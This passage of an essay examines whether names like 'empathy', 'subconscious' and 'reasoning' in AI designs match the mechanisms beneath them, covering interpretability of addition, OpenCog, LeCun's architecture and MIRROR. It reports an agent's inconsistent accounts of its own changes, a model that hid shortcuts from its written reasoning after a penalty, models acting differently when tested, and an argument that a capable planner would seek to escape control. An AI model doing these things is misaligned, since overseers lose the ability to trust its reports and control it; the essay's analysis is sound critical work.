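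Other researchers agree that AI systems are poorly understood. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that we "barely have any scientific understanding" of what these systems can do or where they fail. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says much the same about its own models. The company's tools captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

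Not knowing how something works doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anybody knew how it worked. But they could learn its effects by watching patients who took it, and aspirin acts the same way in a trial as outside one. A capable AI might behave differently during a test if it can tell that somebody is testing it, so the claim about safety is harder to dismiss than the claim that such systems wouldn't work.

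### How language models add

Researchers can now check the parable against real machines, because they have looked inside language models to see how they do addition. Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. One process estimates the sum at roughly 92. In parallel, another finds the last digit exactly, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

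When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method, which people learn at school. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

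Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a line together with positions on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Mathematically, a number *a* becomes a combination of *a* itself and the pairs cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), where T is the length of each dial. The researchers call the resulting shape a helix. To add two numbers, you turn each dial by both amounts:

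| Dial | 21 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 positions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 positions | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 positions | 21 | 16 | 37 |

To check that a model called GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal record of that number with their helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21, against 8.34 when they used the model's own complete record of the right number. The helix's nine quantities therefore produced most of the effect of the complete record. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

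Yudkowsky's imaginary philosophers held that the token for "thirty-seven" needs no internal structure. GPT-J receives 37 as such a token, a single unit with no visible digits. As Yudkowsky said, it needed structure inside the number to add, and it developed that structure in training, without anybody knowing what it would be. But GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, and the best of the three models, Llama3.1-8B, got 98%, while the lookup table in the parable would have scored 100%.

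*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how different this machinery is from a chip's. In its experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, added three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to determine each carry before writing the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The tens and units together contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the answer begins with 6.

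Wen and colleagues found that the model tracks something like the 1.51, and propose that the tracking is noisy. If the amount is 1.98, a small error can push it over 2, and the digit comes out one too high. A chip can't make this mistake because its carry is always exactly 0 or 1. The researchers could often read the correct digit from the model's internal state even when it had written the wrong one.

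*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a failure closer to the one in the parable. A small Llama model trained specifically on arithmetic did badly on numbers with more digits than those it had trained on, even after its internal representation of numbers had improved. It had learned some local structure but not a rule that it could keep applying. Researchers haven't settled whether language models in general learn such rules. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), some studies find a collection of rules of thumb and others find something more like an algorithm.

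All of these are modest models doing addition without written steps or tools. A current assistant can write out the columns or run a line of code, so the results are little guide to how large a sum it can manage. They are more useful as evidence of the kind of mechanisms a network develops when nobody designs them.

### Does human text supply the machinery behind human words?

The word "apple" in a database, with three links to other entries, is a detached lever, a word without the machinery behind it. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a large part of everything people have ever written.

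The best argument that text can supply machinery rests on how language models are trained. A model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary serial number, so McDermott's renaming has happened before training starts, and the model has to recover what it can from the patterns. Memorising every sum on the Web would take a lot of capacity and wouldn't help with new ones, so training pushes the model to develop something that calculates. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) concludes that the demand to predict text accurately can organise a network into something that functions like a computing procedure.

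For example, Anthropic's researchers found that a component of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active on a table of astronomical observations, where it helps to predict the minute at which a measurement ends. It is also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, and helps to predict the year of that volume, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped in the component for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had marked either passage as a sum. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similar evidence on a larger scale, because a tape recorder can't play back a proof that nobody has recorded. It is weaker evidence about what training on text alone can do, since companies also train their models by rewarding success.

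The best argument on the other side is that different machinery can produce the same words. Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is a plain example of a detached lever, because the words matched the human method but the model used a different one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training can make such explanations match what happens inside the model. Success would help, but the explanation and the method would still be separate, and somebody would have to compare them.

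The mismatch does little harm in addition, because anyone can check the answer. The small Llama model had a substitute for addition that worked until the numbers got longer, and its makers could see at once that the sums were wrong. Kindness is harder to check. A model that has read millions of accounts of kind people must have something inside it that predicts what they say and do. That could be a disposition much like a kind person's, or a substitute that matches such a disposition in every situation the training covered.

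## Does the criticism hold against later AI proposals?

### OpenCogPrime

Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCogPrime was one of the AGI projects of 2008, replied to the essay in the comments on Overcoming Bias. He was Research Director at Yudkowsky's institute, though the two did not work closely together. He thought it reasonably likely that his design could lead to human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years, given adequate funding. He estimated that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to test whether the design was good enough, and that $1.5 million a year, with care and some luck, might bring amazing results within three years. He had no proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates. He wrote that it "could be a mistake" but was "not a naive or stupid mistake", and that he had discussed the design with many knowledgeable people.

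*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the design under its later name, CogPrime. Its main diagram has boxes for working memory, long-term memory, emotion, language, motivation, and "deliberative" and "reactive" processes. The design specifies mechanisms for these boxes, although the diagram looks like a tidier version of Mentifex's. The system stores nearly all its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network in which a link can join any number of items, including other links. Working memory is the set of items whose "short-term importance", a number that spreads along the links, is above a threshold. A programmer could still implement that definition if the set were called G0034. Other algorithms draw uncertain conclusions, look for recurring patterns, or evolve small programs by trial and selection.

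The project's programming language, MeTTa, comes with a small example that resembles the fruit network. The program stores three facts: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat, and Sophia is a robot. A query then looks for anything that fits "$x is a robot" and fills the result into "I know $x the robot", which gives "I know Sophia the robot". The word "know" plays no part in the matching, and replacing it with "G0034" would give "I G0034 Sophia the robot" by the same process. Nobody offers this teaching example as evidence of knowledge, but the program only matches a pattern and doesn't know who Sophia is.

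The individual parts mostly survive renaming, then. The weak point is how they are supposed to combine into a mind. Goertzel and colleagues write that "much of the magic of cognition" happens in the interactions between the parts. They call this cognitive synergy, in which a process that gets stuck can translate its half-finished work into a form that another process can use. Their tables list how each process might help the others. For example, when logical inference runs out of steps, it can call on the program-learning part to find new patterns in the concepts involved. This is a sensible goal, but stating it doesn't show how often the help would arrive or whether it would be worth the effort of translating.

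Goertzel did have a principled reason for combining so many methods. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, said he would build an AI to approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning. Goertzel objected that the arguments for that ideal assume unlimited computing power, so he used probability alongside other methods with different strengths. This is a fair defence of a messy design, but it doesn't show that his particular combination of methods is enough.

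By 2026 the project had rebuilt its software almost from scratch, under the name Hyperon, because the old version was hard to use and scale. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel introduces OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon product that an ordinary person can chat with. It runs on standard language models with a thin layer of symbolic memory and reasoning on top, and he says it is not human-level AGI.

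The same post's subtitle makes a bolder claim, that an OmegaClaw agent named Max corrected the mathematics of its honesty module and reprogrammed itself to match. Goertzel had sent Max a paper on honesty, and Max's replies matched terms in it, such as "AuditTask", to parts of its own program. Goertzel regards this as an agent connecting abstract symbols to its own experience. But when he asked a few days later about changing the code, Max listed the new audit components as built but not yet running in its main loop. The evidence from experience is also shaky, because Max reported in two messages that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and in a third that it had exposed two. A language model can easily match one name to another, and doing so doesn't establish that the program audits anything.

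Goertzel's own plan for testing his parts is much stricter. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (Goertzel, 2026) proposes adding one mechanism at a time, comparing the system with and without it under matched conditions, and keeping the mechanism only if it helps. (RSI is recursive self-improvement and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A module that is "highly active but has no measurable causal effect" would get no credit. This improves on McDermott's test, under which a part only has to impress someone without its name. However, when the team planned the work in August 2026, Goertzel noticed that they did not yet have the set of tasks to measure against. He also accepts that the mechanisms might fail to reinforce one another, so the main bet of 2008 was still untested 18 years later.

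The missed date alone proves little, because Goertzel had made it conditional on money he said he didn't have. He had also written that he would still consider the work worthwhile if his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, and would reconsider at a factor of ten. That gives him until at least 2038. The chapter list for *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, a 2026 debate published by Shapira, gives his current date for AGI as 2029. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he doubts that larger language models will reach AGI and names two alternatives, Hyperon and Yann LeCun's world models.

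### LeCun's six modules

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" in June 2022. In it he divides a mind into six modules and is unusually open about which of them he could specify.

| Module | Its job | What the paper specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimate the current state of the world | A trained neural network |
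| World model | Predict what would follow from an action | A training method, in detail |
| Actor | Propose actions | A search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Store states and their costs | A known type of memory network |
| Cost | Measure the agent's "discomfort" | A formula, with a list of possible drives |
| Configurator | Adjust the other modules to the task | Its role, but not how it learns to break a task into steps |

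To plan, the agent proposes a series of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting states, adds up their costs, and adjusts the actions to lower the total. It then carries out the first part of the plan and repeats the process.

The world model is the best developed part of LeCun's proposal. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a later scene. A third network predicts the later numbers from the earlier ones, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real result. Because the system doesn't predict every pixel, it can ignore details like the exact movement of leaves. The networks could make perfect predictions by turning every scene into the same numbers, so LeCun adds penalties that force the numbers to vary from scene to scene and to carry different information from one another. Someone could build all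 this without knowing it was called a world model.

The cost module is another matter. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable "critic" that learns to predict future values of the fixed part. The intrinsic cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

IC(*s*) = *u*₁ × IC₁(*s*) + *u*₂ × IC₂(*s*) + …

Each IC is a built-in drive, and the configurator sets the weights *u*. LeCun suggests drives that make the agent feel good when it has plenty of energy, meets something new, or perceives joy in nearby humans. The last of these is meant to motivate empathy. The formula shows how to add the drives together but not how to compute any of them.

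Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made this objection in a 2023 LessWrong essay, "LeCun's 'A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence' has an unsolved technical alignment problem". He points out that LeCun's paper gives no code for the intrinsic cost and no detailed argument that an AI with such drives would be kind or controllable. He expects the opposite, because a capable planner with these drives would have reasons to escape human control and gain power, both of which would help it satisfy them. He adds that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong grounds for expecting a highly capable AI to be safe.

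To build the drive about joy, somebody has to write a function that turns camera images into a number. If the function detects smiles, forced smiles and photographs of smiling people will also lower the agent's discomfort. Until that function exists, "joy in nearby humans" is a detached lever, a name with no mechanism behind it, and the word "empathy" obscures how much is missing. LeCun usually answers worries about safety by saying that engineers will refine an AI's objectives through experience, much as they made jet engines reliable. He may be right, but he is conceding that the objectives still have to be worked out.

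LeCun and his colleagues have since built versions of the world model. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could plan movements for arms in laboratories it had not seen, so that they picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. It chose the movements by minimizing the distance between the predicted scene and a photograph of the goal, which the researchers supplied. For tasks with several stages, they also supplied photographs of the steps in between. People were therefore doing the work of the intrinsic cost and the configurator, two modules that the 2022 paper had left mostly unspecified.

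### Agents with a "subconscious"

Many recent designs build an agent from several copies of an existing language model, with parts named "memory", "planner" or "critic". Hsing (2025), in *MIRROR*, describes one with more ambitious names than most. MIRROR is meant to help chatbots remember what matters in a long conversation and draws on theories of human consciousness, memory and inner speech. Each of its three parts is a language model with its own instructions.

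| Part | How its instructions begin | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue Manager | "I am the subconscious" | Writes short notes headed reasoning, memory and goal |
| Cognitive Controller | "I am the core awareness" | Rewrites a running summary from the new notes and the old summary, without seeing the conversation |
| Talker | "I am the voice" | Answers the user, with the latest summary to hand |

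The first two parts work after the Talker has replied, while the user is reading and typing. Hsing calls the three sets of notes "parallel cognitive threads", after a theory in which specialised processes in the brain run side by side. But the program doesn't produce the notes in parallel. A single request to the model generates all three, one after another.

The test used 337 conversations from a benchmark called CuRaTe. In each, a user mentions something important, asks a few unrelated questions, and then asks one where the earlier fact matters. For example, a user who mentioned trauma from an avalanche later asks about a skiing trip in the Alps. Another language model judges whether the answer takes the earlier fact into account. Hsing ran seven models alone, with each half of the added machinery, and with both halves. The table shows the average and the results for three of the seven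 models.

| Success rate | Model alone | Notes only | Summary only | Full MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 69% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 72% | 71% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 78% | 87% | 82% |

The full system helped every model, but the summary alone brought 12 of the 15 points, and Claude did better without the "subconscious" than with it. Hsing also predicted that the gains would grow with the number of competing demands in the conversation. The relative gain was 21% when only the user's own needs mattered, and 30%, 16% and 41% when one, two and three other people had conflicting preferences. The largest gain came with the most competing demands, as predicted, but the drop to 16% doesn't fit the prediction.

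McDermott's test needs some care here, because names make no difference to how a LISP program runs, but the instructions to a language model are part of its input. The word "subconscious" changes the probability of every word that follows, and the model will probably write in a looser, more associative way because it has learned from a great deal of text about the subconscious. In MIRROR's code, renaming the variable `internal_narrative` to G0034 would change nothing, but renaming the heading "My Current Internal Narrative" could change the answers, because that heading is in the text the Talker receives.

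In Yudkowsky's terms, the word is a lever that somebody has reattached to some machinery, but not necessarily to the machinery it had in people. If the scores fell when "subconscious" became "component G0034", that would show that the word affects the model, but not that the model has a subconscious, because a word can improve performance without being an accurate description.

The higher scores don't show it either, because note-taking is a plainer explanation. The Controller's instructions are to identify "the MOST IMPORTANT FACTS" and note "POTENTIAL PITFALLS". A system that writes down the avalanche before the unrelated questions arrive, and rereads its notes before answering, ought to do better whatever its parts are called. Hsing's experiments switch whole parts on and off but don't compare the first-person wording with neutral wording, a comparison Hsing lists among the theory's predictions.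 A fair test would need a version with meaningless names and another with plain instructions to keep notes, each using the same amount of text. Hsing says that MIRROR tests functional principles and doesn't claim to copy the brain's mechanisms. That is a reasonable limit, but the same scores would also support the principle that taking notes helps.

### "Reasoning" and "thinking"

Melanie Mitchell applied McDermott's complaint to the whole field in 2021. Her examples included IBM's claim that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and DeepMind's talk of how well its Go program "thought" it was doing. She also criticised the names of tests. Researchers called one benchmark "General Language Understanding Evaluation", so when programs beat the human score on it, journalists could report that machines understood language better than people. Mitchell allowed that such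 words are often shorthand, but she thought they misled the public and unconsciously shaped how experts saw their own systems.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the word "glosslighting" for using a term with a narrow technical definition in a way that evokes its everyday meaning, while remaining able to fall back on the definition when challenged. One of their examples is the 2022 paper that popularised "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Another example is "agent", which in practice often means a loop that generates text, calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

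LaCroix and colleagues object that researchers can foresee how the public will misunderstand words like "agent", and that investors and the press reward the misunderstanding. They don't accuse anyone of plotting, and they accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history and that sciences normally begin with everyday words and then define them more precisely. They end with McDermott's G0034 and recommend "colourless" terms.

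One defence of these words is that specialists know what they mean by them. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, which advises language researchers on talking to journalists, points out that "learn" has been a technical word since a 1959 paper on a program that played checkers. Researchers widely use "predict" and "read" without implying a mind, but they still disagree about "understand", "reason" and "think". Wilson suggests explaining what such a word means in context, replacing it where a plainer one will do, and tolerating some metaphor from the public. He also sees a double standard when some critics argue that language models can't think because their accuracy collapses on very complex tasks, since people have such limits too and nobody concludes that they can't think.

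The defence works for "predict", where the definition contains everything the researcher goes on to use. It can also work for "reasoning", if the word just means the text that a model writes before its answer. "Models answer more accurately when they write G0034 first" is a clear claim that experiments can check. LaCroix and colleagues sometimes treat a plain description as though it settled what a system can't do. A neutral label can also leave a system's workings unexplained. "Statistical token prediction" is accurate for much of what language models do, but it would not have led anyone to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

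The everyday meaning of "reasoning" misleads people when they infer something from it that the definition doesn't support, such as that the text records why the model did what it did. Claude's account of carrying the 1 in an addition has already shown that the text can differ from the real process. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", a Google report of October 2026, describes a more worrying case. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which on the everyday reading would mean it had become more honest in its work. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave them out of the text. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write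 in their reasoning.
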